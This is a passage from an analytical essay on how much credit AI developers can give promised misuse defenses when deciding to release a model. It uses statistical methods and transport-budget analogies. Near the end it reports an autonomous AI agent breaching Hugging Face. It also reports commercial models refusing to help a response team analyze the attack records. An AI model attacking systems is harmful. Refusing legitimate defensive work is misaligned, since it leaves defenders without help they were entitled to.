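These intervals assume that the 12 outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that the promises came from three industry pledges, with four companies making the same promise in each. If a shared technical standard is late, all four companies may be late, so the fourth case adds little information to the first three. Surgeons who study artificial joints have the same problem when a patient has two artificial joints. Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues (2011) warn in *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* that counting both joints as separate cases often makes intervals too narrow.

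A common correction is to calculate the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, and r is the correlation within clusters, from 0 if the outcomes in a cluster are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With clusters of four and a correlation of 0.5, the 12 promises carry the information of

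12 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 4.8 cases.

Chaplin and Dwan (2023) explain in *Cluster-randomized controlled trials* that the successes must be divided by the same 2.5, so the 3 arrivals become 1.2. The raw rate is still 25 percent. With Laplace's prior, the estimate becomes 2.2/6.8, or 32 percent, and the 90 percent interval widens from 11–49 percent to 8–63 percent.

The calculation depends on r, which can't be measured well from three clusters. Chaplin and Dwan suggest taking a value from a similar study and checking how much the result changes with other plausible values. For the 12 promises, a correlation of 0.2 gives 7.5 effective cases, 0.8 gives 3.5, and 1 gives 3, one for each pledge.

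Correlation reduces the effective number of cases most for large agreements. The dated White House commitments of December 2026 would add 30 entries to a register, all from one accord. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, they would count as 30/15.5, or about two independent cases. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as fewer than eight.

### Promises whose outcome is still unknown

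A developer who wants to know whether a defense will exist two years from now needs the chance that it arrives by then. An on-time rate does not give this chance, because it leaves out defenses that arrive late but still within the two years. The chance is hard to estimate because the scorer has not followed every past promise for that long.

Suppose that three more of the 12 countermeasures arrived late, in months 20, 22 and 30. The other six have not arrived. The scorer has followed two of these for the full 36 months. The other four are unfinished cases, which the scorer has followed for only 15, 16, 18 and 26 months.

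The Kaplan–Meier method uses each promise for as long as the scorer has followed it. At each arrival, it asks what share of the promises still open and under observation did not arrive, then multiplies these shares together. The result is the chance that a promise is still undelivered:

| Month of arrival | Promises still open and followed | Share that did not arrive | Chance of still being undelivered |
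|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 12 | 11/12 | 92% |
| 9 | 11 | 10/11 | 83% |
| 12 | 10 | 9/10 | 75% |
| 20 | 6 | 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 22 | 5 | 4/5 | 50% |
| 30 | 3 | 2/3 | 33% |

The number of open promises falls from nine after month 12 to six in month 20 because the scorer's information on three of them ends between those months. Each of the three counts in full until its information ends and not afterward. The chance of arrival is 100 percent minus the last column, so it is 25 percent by month 12, 50 percent by month 24 and 67 percent by month 36.

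Two simpler methods give different answers:

| Arrival by | Count unfinished cases as failures | Drop unfinished cases | Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Month 12 | 3/12 = 25% | 3/12 = 25% | 25% |
| Month 24 | 5/12 = 42% | 5/9 = 56% | 50% |
| Month 36 | 6/12 = 50% | 6/8 = 75% | 67% |

Counting unfinished cases as failures makes the rate too low, since some of the countermeasures may still arrive in time. Dropping those cases makes it too high, because recent promises are then counted only if the countermeasure arrived quickly. A scorer could avoid both errors by using only promises made at least 36 months ago, whatever their outcome, but would lose the information from newer ones.

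Research on software repair shows how leaving out unfinished cases can mislead. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) reports a median of 1,668 days, or more than four and a half years, before a patch was available for critical flaws. The figures, in which patching seemed to get faster in recent years, leave out flaws that still have no patch. The data stop at the end of 2024, so a flaw recorded in early 2022 could show a delay of at most about three years. Recent flaws would therefore look quick to patch even if patching had not become faster.

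Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, applied the Kaplan–Meier method to flaws in Linux, treating those without a fix at the end of the study as unfinished. They found that developers fixed newer versions of Linux sooner, while a flaw's official severity made almost no difference. But they excluded cases with no recorded fix date, which may have removed some of the unfixed flaws that the method is designed to keep.

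The method assumes that the unfinished promises have the same prospects as older ones that were still open at the same age. The estimate will be too low if AI has made recent development faster, and too high if companies have started promising harder things.

Nor should a scorer take the rate from the first year and assume that it continues. With a 25 percent chance of arrival each year, 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent, of promises would arrive within three years. Election pledges do not follow such a steady pattern. Duval (2018), in *Les promesses électorales*, dated the fulfillment of 828 pledges by Canadian governments, counting partial fulfillment as success:

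| Year in office | Pledges still open at the start | Fulfilled that year | Share of open pledges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 828 | 286 | 35% |
| Second | 542 | 165 | 30% |
| Third | 377 | 86 | 23% |
| Fourth or later | 291 | 28 | 10% |

The last column, calculated from Duval's counts, is too low for the later years because the total still includes open pledges from governments that had already lost power. But Duval also followed each pledge by quarter, only for as long as its government lasted, and still found a sharp drop after about two years. Companies may follow a different pattern, because governments face new demands and the next election. Even so, a countermeasure promised two years ago and not yet delivered may well be less likely to arrive than one promised recently.

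### Why a canceled promise is not unfinished

Suppose the scorer now learns that the information on two promises ended in months 15 and 16 because the companies had canceled them, not because the promises were recent. The calculation above assumed that these two were as likely to arrive later as the promises that were still open, when they had almost no chance of arriving.

Statisticians call cancellation a competing outcome, an event that prevents the one being studied. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes it as a common mistake to treat a competing outcome like an ordinary unfinished case. An unfinished countermeasure can still arrive after it leaves the data, but a cancelled one never will.

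Ranstam and colleagues illustrate the error with five patients who have artificial hips. One dies after three years, one needs a replacement after five, one dies after seven, and two are alive with their original hips after ten. The Kaplan–Meier method drops the first patient from the count at death, so the risk of replacement is one in four, or 25 percent. Yet only one of the five needed a replacement, which is 20 percent. In a Danish register of 84,843 operations, the Kaplan–Meier risk was 4.3 percent after five years, compared with 4.1 percent when patients who died stayed in the count. After ten years, by which time more patients had died, the figures were 8.5 and 7.2 percent.

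The correct method, which Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, set out in two steps, gives what is called the cumulative incidence. The scorer first calculates the chance that a promise is still open, meaning neither delivered nor canceled. Multiplying that by the share of open promises that then arrive gives the added chance of arrival. For the 12 promises, the calculation runs as follows:

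1. By month 12, 25 percent have arrived and 75 percent are open.
2. Companies cancel two of the nine open promises, which leaves 75 × 7/9 = 58.3 percent open.
3. The promise followed for 18 months leaves the count. Two of the remaining six arrive by month 24, which adds 58.3 × 2/6 = 19.4 points and brings the total to 44 percent. The share still open falls to 38.9 percent.
4. The promise followed for 26 months leaves the count. One of the remaining three arrives by month 36, which adds 38.9 × 1/3 = 13 points and brings the total to 57 percent.

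The chances of arrival are now 25, 44 and 57 percent, compared with 25, 50 and 67 percent before. The 57 percent figure is fragile because it depends on three promises. If the countermeasure that arrived in month 30 had taken longer than 36 months, the figure would have stayed at 44 percent. If one more had arrived by then, it would have been 70 percent.

The higher Kaplan–Meier figures still have a use. Ranstam and colleagues argue that they suit a patient considering surgery, who wants to know how the implant will do if they live long enough, while a hospital planning its budget needs the cumulative incidence. For a countermeasure, the Kaplan–Meier figure roughly estimates the chance of arrival if nobody cancels, provided that the canceled projects would otherwise have done as well as the rest. Because a canceled detector protects nobody, a release decision usually needs the lower figure,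 the cumulative incidence.

Companies don't always announce a cancellation. Apple said it had dropped its plan to scan photos, but OpenAI stopped mentioning Media Manager. A scorer could count a promise as canceled after a fixed period of silence, such as 24 months, and also show the result without that rule. If the companies had quietly abandoned all four of the promises with short records, the chance of arrival by month 36 would be 50 percent, the same as when the scorer counts them as failures. If they had abandoned none, it would be 67 percent.

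### How a small class can borrow from a larger one

Suppose the scorer also has a small class of 4 promises that closely match a new one, and 3 of the promised countermeasures arrived on time. A larger class of 120 technology promises has an on-time rate of 25 percent. Using only the small class gives an estimate of 75 percent, based on very little evidence. Merging the two classes gives about 27 percent but ignores any real difference between them.

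Partial pooling is a compromise in which the small class keeps part of its own rate and borrows the rest from the larger class. The less data the small class has, the more it borrows. One simple version gives the larger class the weight of a fixed number of cases. If that number is 8, the larger class contributes 8 × 0.25 = 2 successes, and the estimate is

(3 + 2) / (4 + 8) = 42 percent.

The small class supplies 4 of the 12 cases, so its own record determines a third of the estimate. If the class had 40 promises with 30 on-time arrivals, the estimate would be 32/48, or 67 percent, much closer to the class's own rate of 75 percent. The calculation uses the beta-binomial formula again, with a = 2 and b = 6, but the prior now comes from other cases instead of a hopeful or skeptical guess.

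A tutorial for the statistical software Stan uses the 1970 baseball season to show why borrowing from other cases helps. In their first 45 turns at bat, Roberto Clemente got a hit 40 percent of the time and Max Alvis 16 percent, while the average for all 18 players in the data was 27 percent. Over the rest of the season, Clemente's rate fell to 35 percent and Alvis's rose to 20 percent. Both early records partly reflected luck, so moving them toward the average would have given better forecasts.

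The weight of 8 was a choice, because two classes give too little information to estimate it. With many classes, a computer can estimate the weight from how much their rates differ, and the more they differ, the less each should borrow. A weight of 2 would give 58 percent and a weight of 20 would give 33 percent, so the scorer should report results for a few weights. Pooling can't correct a bad choice of larger class.

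### What to publish with the rate

The scorer should publish enough for someone else to redo the calculation. For the 12 invented promises, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counts | 12 promises: 6 arrived, 2 canceled, 4 not delivered by their last check |
| Stage of arrival | Available to the intended users |
| Dates | Promises made from January 2023 to June 2025; outcomes checked on 5 December 2026 |
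| On-time arrival | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Estimate and 90% interval | 32%, from 8 to 63%, with Laplace's prior |
| Clusters | Three pledges with four promises each; assumed correlation 0.5 |
| Arrival by months 12, 24 and 36 | 25%, 44% and 57%, with cancellation as a competing outcome |
| On-time arrival if a working prototype is enough | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| On-time arrival if a detector must still catch half its targets after simple evasion | 1 of 12 (8%) |

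A developer worried about determined attackers should start from the 1 in 12 in the last row and repeat the calculations for that stage. Laplace's rule gives 2/14, or 14 percent, before any correction for clusters. A reader in 2028 can use the dates to check the four undelivered promises again and update the figures.

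## How does the rate become a discount when a release threshold is set?

A base rate affects a release decision only when someone uses it to reduce the protection assumed in that decision. British transport planners have made a similar correction since the early 2000s by adding a percentage to the estimated cost of a new road or railway, based on how far similar projects went over budget.

### How transport planners correct a budget

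Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, calculated uplifts (percentages to add to cost estimates) for the British government. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) describes his method, reference class forecasting. A planner chooses a class of similar finished projects and lists how far each one exceeded its budget. The planner then decides how much risk of exceeding the new budget is acceptable, and uses the list to find the uplift that keeps the risk to that level.

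Suppose ten past roads had cost overruns of −5, 0, 4, 8, 14, 16, 22, 30, 40 and 90 percent. An uplift of 30 percent would have covered eight of the ten, so it leaves about a 20 percent risk of exceeding the budget. An uplift of 15 percent would have covered five, which leaves a 50 percent risk. Flyvbjerg's real figures for roads are close to these. By his figures, a motorway estimated at £100 million needs a budget of £115 million if the planners accept a 50 percent risk, and £132 million if they accept 20 percent.

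Consultants repeated the exercise for the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) with 977 roads instead of 172, and 355 rail projects instead of 46. These are the uplifts at the final decision to build:

| Type of project | 2004, 50% risk | 2004, 20% risk | 2020, 50% risk | 2020, 20% risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
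| Rail | 40% | 57% | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 20% | 62% |

The rail uplift for a 50 percent risk fell by half once the class was larger. The mix of projects may have changed too, but 46 cases were evidently too few to give a stable figure. The consultants consider fewer than 20 projects too small a class for the method, and many classes of past countermeasures will be smaller than that.

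The uplift also depends on how early the estimate is made. For rail, the uplift that leaves a 20 percent risk is 121 percent when a project is only an outline and 60 percent at the final decision. The uplift for a 50 percent risk is 19 percent at both stages, so the main change as planning advances is a lower risk of a very large overrun. In *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), the Department for Transport tells planners to use average overruns, which also fall with each stage, from 46 to 20 percent for roads and from 69 to 42 percent for IT projects. A developer could likewise apply a larger discount to a detector that exists only as a plan than to one that outsiders are already testing.

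### Did the forecasts improve?

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after it made the method compulsory in 2003. Their average overrun was 5 percent, compared with 38 percent in an earlier study. Planners had aimed for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, and 62 percent of the projects did. In the United States, where planners used a different method and aimed for a 70 percent chance, only 53 percent of 68 projects stayed within budget.

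The fall from 38 to 5 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The 38 percent comes from a study of 50 large public projects of many kinds, not only transport. Park also had to leave out canceled projects, which may have included some of the worst. The fall also doesn't mean that roads became cheaper to build, because the later budgets already included the uplift. The British success rate could be partly luck. If each project had a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, at least 24 of 39 would do so about one time in ten. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the American shortfall.

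In a note accompanying its *Optimism bias study* (2017), the Department for Transport reported that rail estimates, with the uplifts and contingencies then in use, rose by only 7 percent on average. The method therefore seems to make budgets more accurate on average, but it cannot make every budget accurate. One of Park's British projects exceeded its budget by 176 percent.

Experts disagree about why projects go over budget. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, reported that a critic, Love, thought Flyvbjerg had "fooled many people" into blaming delusion and deception. Planners calculate an uplift from outcomes, so it does not depend on who is right. But Flyvbjerg doubted that the method would help much where planners understate costs on purpose. Kahneman, whose work on the outside view led to the method, told Park that it should work there too if an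 independent body does the checking. Park's results favor Kahneman's view, which is encouraging for AI countermeasures because companies may also make optimistic promises on purpose.

A known discount could still change what companies promise. Park mentions the worry that planners will become more optimistic once they know someone will correct their forecasts. A vendor that expects its promises to count for half could promise more. The discount would then have to be calculated from promises that companies made after they knew about it.

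A review panel also objected that one uplift for a whole class is too crude. It wrote in the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) that such estimates are "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". The panel wanted planners to account for each project's geology, permissions and likely causes of delay. For countermeasures, this is an argument for estimating coverage and performance separately for each defense, as far as the evidence allows.

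### The credit for a promised defense

A road that goes over budget usually still gets built, while a promised detector may never arrive, may reach only some of the people who need it, or may work badly. One uplift cannot describe all of this. The credit, the part of the projected hardening that remains after the discount, needs a factor for each way of falling short:

credit = promised reduction × chance of arrival by the date × share of exposure covered × share of promised performance achieved.

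The promised reduction is how much the company says its defense will cut harm. The date is when the release decision starts to rely on the defense. Exposure is the harmful activity the defense would have to cover, weighted by how much harm that activity does. The last factor compares how much the defense cuts harm where people use it with how much the company promised.

In the invented example used earlier, a model would cause 100 units of harm with today's defenses, the developer's limit was 30, and a company promised a detector that would cut the harm by 80 percent. Suppose that similar promises have a 40 percent chance of arriving by the release date, that detectors which arrive cover half of the exposure, and that they achieve 60 percent of the promised performance. The credit is

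0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.096,

and the expected harm is 100 × (1 − 0.096) = 90.4. The model passed when the promise counted in full, but with the discount it fails by a wide margin.

Even if the detector were certain to arrive on time, the credit would rise only to 0.24 and the harm would be 76. To reduce the harm to 30, the developer needs a credit of at least 0.7. The last three factors would then have to multiply to at least 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, or about 96 percent each if they are equal.

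The discount also lowers the release threshold. If the developer counts the full promise, it can release models that would do up to 150 units of harm against today's defenses. With a credit of 0.096, that limit falls to 30/0.904, or about 33 units.

### Getting the arrival and coverage factors right

The chance that a defense arrives by the end of a period overstates the protection during it. In the set of 12 invented promises from the previous section, the chance of arrival by month 24 was 44 percent, and the arrivals came in months 6, 9, 12, 20 and 22. If a developer releases a model on the day of the promise and the harm is spread evenly over two years, the defense is in place for an average of 18 percent of that time. The developer should use 0.18 for the arrival factor instead of 0.44.

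Coverage is easy to overstate because people who want to do harm can move to platforms that don't use the defense. Suppose half of all harmful images are on platforms that use the detector, but half the people posting them switch to other platforms once it is running. The share of exposure covered falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the credit falls to 0.048, and the expected harm rises to 95.2. For a small group of determined attackers, the covered share could be close to zero even if most of the public uses the defense.

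### Counting the same failure twice

Each factor should cover only losses that the others leave out. The 40 percent in the example is the chance that a detector becomes available. Suppose the scorer had instead calculated how often a promised detector was available, widely used and effective, and found a rate of 12 percent. That rate already includes most of the losses from poor coverage and evasion. If success meant full coverage and full performance, the credit would be 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096, the same as before. Multiplying again by 0.5 and 0.6 would reduce the credit to 0.029 and make the detector look almost worthless.

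In practice, success usually means passing a cut-off, such as covering at least half of the relevant activity, so a detector can pass and still leave much of that activity uncovered. The developer then needs factors for coverage and performance, but should calculate them only from the detectors that passed.

Transport planners have a similar problem. They can add up the likely costs of a project's specific risks, or they can apply an uplift based on past overruns. The Department for Transport's 2024 guidance treats these as "alternative approaches when reporting overall scheme costs", because past overruns often came from the same kinds of risk that planners would list, so using both would count those risks twice. The uplifts are also meant for estimates with no allowance for risk. Similarly, if a company has measured a 95 percent cut in harm in its laboratory and cautiously promises 80 percent,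 the developer should compare the 80 with the record of earlier promises, not with how far detectors fell short of their laboratory results.

### When the factors move together

Multiplying the average coverage by the average performance gives the right answer only if the two are unrelated. Suppose the detector has an equal chance of turning out in one of two ways. The averages are 0.5 and 0.6 in both rows of this table, but the expected harm is different:

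| How coverage and performance are related | First outcome | Second outcome | Average of the two products | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Good detectors spread widely | Coverage 0.9, performance 0.9 | Coverage 0.1, performance 0.3 | 0.42 | 86.6 |
| Popular detectors attract more evasion | Coverage 0.9, performance 0.3 | Coverage 0.1, performance 0.9 | 0.18 | 94.2 |

The simple formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which falls between them. Both patterns are plausible, because customers prefer tools that work and attackers have more reason to study a tool that everyone uses. Multiplying coverage by performance for each past case and then averaging the results would fix this, but it requires both figures for the same cases, and at least one is unknown for most of the cases described so far.

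### Why an average can mislead

The expected harm of 90.4 is an average of two possible outcomes. There is a 60 percent chance that the detector doesn't arrive and the harm is 100, and a 40 percent chance that it arrives and the harm is 76. Both are above the limit, so using the average leads to the same conclusion here as using either outcome.

It can mislead when the outcomes are on different sides of the limit. Suppose another model would do 50 units of harm without a detector and 10 with one, and the detector has a 60 percent chance of arriving. The expected harm is

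0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26,

which is within the limit. Yet four times in ten the detector will be missing and the harm will be 50.

With IT projects, the opposite mistake is to judge the risk by the typical case, which hides the large overruns. In the 2020 transport data, which included 5,303 IT projects, the median overrun was zero, so at least half cost no more than planned. The average was 42 percent because some projects went far over budget.

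A developer can instead count only the reduction in harm that it expects to get at least 90 percent of the time. If a defense has a 40 percent chance of arriving on time, it provides no reduction in the other 60 percent of cases, so the developer counts nothing for it. The same is true for any defense with less than a 90 percent chance of arriving on time, however effective it would be.

Flyvbjerg's advice on budgets helps in choosing between these rules. An investor who pays for many projects can reasonably accept a 50 percent risk of overrun on each, because savings on some can cover overruns on others. A single project with no access to more money needs a safer budget. Similarly, an average rule suits harms that are modest and reversible. If a model helps people send junk advertising and the promised filter is late, the developer can restrict the model and repair most of the damage. But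 if a model could help someone cause thousands of deaths, a better-than-expected outcome with another model would not make up for them. A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Severe or irreversible harm is therefore a strong reason to demand high confidence that the countermeasure will arrive on time.

Such a rule is very hard to satisfy with the evidence now available. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a scorer would need eight arrivals in eight past promises to estimate a 90 percent chance. For the lower end of the 90 percent interval to reach that level, the scorer would need 28 arrivals in 28 promises. The release rule also treats an 89 percent chance of arrival the same as a 1 percent chance, so a developer who follows it will sometimes hold back a useful model even though the defense was very likely to arrive.

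Several promised defenses can pass together even if none would pass alone, as long as they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If three detectors each have an independent 60 percent chance of arriving, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one will, so the developer can count on the protection that any one of them would give.

### Will defenders finish before attackers catch up?

So far, a defense has counted as on time if it was ready when the model came out. For software repair, it may also have to be ready before attackers get an equally capable model elsewhere. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get one. A state agency or a criminal group may be able to steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign one. A small team of volunteer maintainers usually can't, so keeping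 a model private may delay some defenders more than the most dangerous attackers.

Commey calculates the chance that a defender-first window gives defenders a head start. Selected defenders get the model at once and finish deploying their protection at a rate of m per year, so the average wait is 1/m years. Attackers find a substitute at a rate of s per year. The developer releases the model to everyone after t years. Defenders have a head start only if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

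The chance that the defenders finish in a very short interval du at time u is me^(−mu)du. The chance that the attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to t gives

∫₀ᵗ me^(−mu) e^(−su) du = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defenders would win if no public release ended the race. The part in brackets is the chance that one side finishes before the window closes.

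In one of Commey's examples, m is 0.5, s is 4 and t is one year. Defenders then need two years on average, while attackers need three months. The chance of a head start is

0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.111 × 0.989 ≈ 0.11.

A longer window would hardly help, as the table shows. (The last row uses Commey's baseline rates, and the third row changes only the defenders' speed.)

| Average time for defenders | Average time for attackers | Window | Chance of a head start |
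|---|---|---|---:|
| 2 years | 3 months | 3 months | 7.5% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1 year | 50% |
| 2 years | 3 months | Endless | 11% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 1 year | 70% |

A developer who hopes to protect people with a defender-first window should therefore look first at how fast defenders can deploy. In this example, extending the window from one year to forever raises the chance by about a tenth of a percentage point, while making defenders eight times faster raises it from 11 to 50 percent.

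Even the 11 percent may be too high. Commey assumes that each side's chance of finishing in a given week stays the same however long it has been working, so some defenders finish almost immediately. Real deployment has steps that take time, such as waiting for users to install the patches from Project Glasswing. If deployment always took exactly two years, no defender would finish within a one-year window. The assumption also rules out a single event that changes the race for everyone, such as a company publishing a powerful model that any attacker can download.

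Commey's formula assumes that the defense works once deployed. Its result can replace the chance of arrival in the credit formula, but the developer still has to multiply by coverage and performance. For the detector, this gives 0.8 × 0.11 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.026 and an expected harm of 97.4. The earlier 40 percent should not be included too, because m already describes how long defenders take. If there is a real chance that nobody ever builds the defense, the developer should choose a lower m or multiply by the chance that someone does. This use of the formula is also strict, because it gives no credit to defenders who finish second, although they still gain some protection.

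Commey's answer to whether a head start justifies withholding a model depends heavily on the inputs. Commey compares four policies: keeping control of the model, a defender-first window, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumed values, publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent, a defender-first window in 31 percent, and keeping control in 18 percent. Narrowing the input ranges lowered the share for keeping control to 8 percent, and widening them raised it to 32 percent. Commey chose the values to illustrate the argument and warns against reading these shares as probabilities.

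### When both sides get a better model

Faster defenders gain less if attackers speed up as well. Landolt and colleagues built a game around the software repair steps whose estimates appeared at the start. The laboratory moves first by choosing how many weeks to keep a new model from the attacker. The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit one to three flaws over 48 weeks. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and an attack does less damage as more users install the patch. Landolt and colleagues work backward from the last week to find each side's best strategy, then choose the delay that gives the defender the best result after subtracting a penalty for each week.

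The defender gained much more from having a better model than the attacker than from both sides having a better model. The defender's result is in units of damage, where one unit is a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. When both sides had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the result was −13.79. When both had Claude Mythos Preview, it was hardly better, at −13.22, and the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the result improved to −9.47 and the attack frequency fell to 0.26.

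Their estimates for the separate steps help to explain this. Adding up the average waits for a single flaw gives these times when both sides have the same model:

| Model that both sides have | Weeks until the patch ships | Weeks until the exploit works |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 7 |

Both sides become much faster, but the attacker gains more and overtakes the defender. Landolt and colleagues assume that a better model does not shorten the nine-week wait for users to install the patch. If AI agents could also install patches quickly, a shared improvement might help defenders much more.

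For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best defender-first window in the game is 24 weeks with two flaws and about 12 with one. The best length also depends on the assumed cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues could not take from public data. They are more confident that some window is better than none. When they drew many sets of values from the range of their estimates, having a window was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, depending on which models they compared.

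That range probably understates the uncertainty, because one language model, GPT-5.1, played all five experts behind the estimates. The copies are likely to share the model's mistakes, so their disagreement is a poor measure of how wrong they could be. The game also lets the defender see exactly how far the attacker has got. Landolt and colleagues think this overstates the defender's strength but doesn't change which policy is best.

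A more serious limit for a release decision is that the game assumes the attacker cannot get a comparable model anywhere else during the window. In Commey's formula, the chance that attackers still have no substitute after t years is e^(−st). After 24 weeks, or 0.46 years, that chance is about 65 percent at Commey's baseline rate of s = 0.95 per year. At the rate of 4 in the example above, it is only 16 percent, so attackers would usually have a substitute before the window ended.

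Nobody has measured the real rate. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. If attackers wait that long on average, the chance that the gap lasts 24 weeks is 25 to 45 percent. Commey cautions that the lag and the attackers' wait are different quantities. A well-funded attacker might steal a model before a comparable one is public, while a poorer one might be unable to run a model that anyone can download.

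## Should future defenses be credited before they exist?

A developer that discounts a promised defense still gives it some weight in the decision to release. A stricter developer could give the defense no weight until it works, or count each part only after an outsider has checked it. These rules differ mainly in who bears the consequences when the promise fails.

### Three rules for one detector

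Under discounted credit, the developer counts the promised defense at a reduced value and can release the model immediately. Under a no-credit rule, the developer waits until the whole defense is in place. Under a milestone rule, the developer publishes a list of checks in advance and widens access as outsiders confirm them, so a half-finished defense earns half credit once that half is verified.

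Suppose a model would cause 50 units of harm a year with today's defenses, and the developer's limit is 30 a year, or 60 over two years. A company promises a detector that would cut the harm by 80 percent. There is a 70 percent chance that the detector will cover half of the exposure after three months and all of it after six, and a 30 percent chance that it will never arrive.

At half coverage, the harm falls to 50 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 30 units a year, and at full coverage to 10. If the developer releases the model today and the detector arrives, the harm is 12.5 units in the first three months, 7.5 in the next three and 15 in the remaining 18, or 35 in total. If the detector never arrives, the harm is 100. The expected harm over two years is

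0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 100 = 54.5,

so discounted credit allows an immediate release. The no-credit rule delays it by at least six months. The milestone rule allows it after three months, provided that an independent laboratory has confirmed the 80 percent cut and platforms with half of the exposure have switched the detector on.

| Rule | If the detector arrives | If it never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted credit | 35 units of harm, no delay | 100 units of harm, no delay |
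| No credit until in place | 15 units of harm, 6 months' delay | No harm, but no public release |
| Verified milestones | 22.5 units of harm, 3 months' delay | No harm, but no public release |

If a promised defense is given discounted credit and then doesn't arrive on time, the model harms people who had no say in its release. Under the no-credit rule, the developer loses revenue, and everyone who would have used the model well, including for defense, loses the chance to do so.

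The milestone rule can also fail if a check passes when it should not. If attackers learn to evade the detector and the real cut is only 20 percent, a release at half coverage causes 45 units of harm a year, not 30. The public suffers the extra harm until someone notices the error.

### What waiting costs defenders

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, the company's response team wanted AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The team first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. The incident shows that restrictions meant for attackers can delay a defender in an emergency, but it is only one case and does not show that releasing more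 models would have prevented the attack.

Waiting also prevents less harm if a rival releases a similar model. In the example, suppose the detector never arrives and another company publishes an equally capable model after six months. If attackers use that model, they cause 75 units of harm over the remaining 18 months whatever the first developer does. Withholding then prevents 25 units of harm instead of 100. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

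A rival's plans reduce the harm that the developer can prevent by waiting, but they don't affect whether the detector will arrive. The developer should therefore lower its estimate of preventable harm openly, with evidence about the rival. If it gives the detector more credit instead, it will overestimate how well protected people are, whoever releases the model.

### Adaptation buffers

Some researchers think that society will have to adapt to dangerous capabilities because nobody can contain them for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that keeping a given ability away from terrorists becomes more invasive and less effective each year because AI gets cheaper so quickly. The first model with that ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a similar model can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of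 years later.

Toner calls the period between the first such model and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could train power grid operators, build new security tools into widely used software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of the ability somewhat, for instance by keeping their newest models private, or researchers can forecast it earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

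In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues make a similar case for adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm an AI ability does once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. They recommend adaptation as a complement to restrictions, not a replacement. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI development might have to slow to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

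These arguments are good reasons to start building defenses early and not wait for perfect ones. They are weaker reasons to count a defense before it exists, because having time to prepare doesn't guarantee that people will. Toner acknowledges that her own proposal could fail because the buffer may be too short, the preparations may be too hard, or several threats may arrive at once. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. For cyber abilities, AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months suggests a buffer far shorter than a couple of years.

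### Incentives and released weights

The main argument against crediting promises is that the people who make them often gain from a release. A developer that expects revenue from a new model has a reason to believe in a promised detector, and the detector's maker has a reason to encourage that belief. The estimate can therefore be too high even if both are honest.

The bias can also work against release. Commey points out that keeping control of a model protects subscription revenue and makes customers dependent on the developer, so a company may withhold a model for longer than the public interest requires. Publishing weights can also benefit a company that wants its model to become a standard, while others suffer the harm from misuse. Because the developer's preference is a poor guide to what is best for everyone else, someone without a stake in the release should estimate how much credit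 future defenses deserve.

The second objection applies mainly to models that people can download. In the example, suppose that the developer runs the model on its own servers and withdraws it after six months if the detector has not arrived. The harm then stops at 25 units instead of reaching 100, and the expected harm of releasing today falls to

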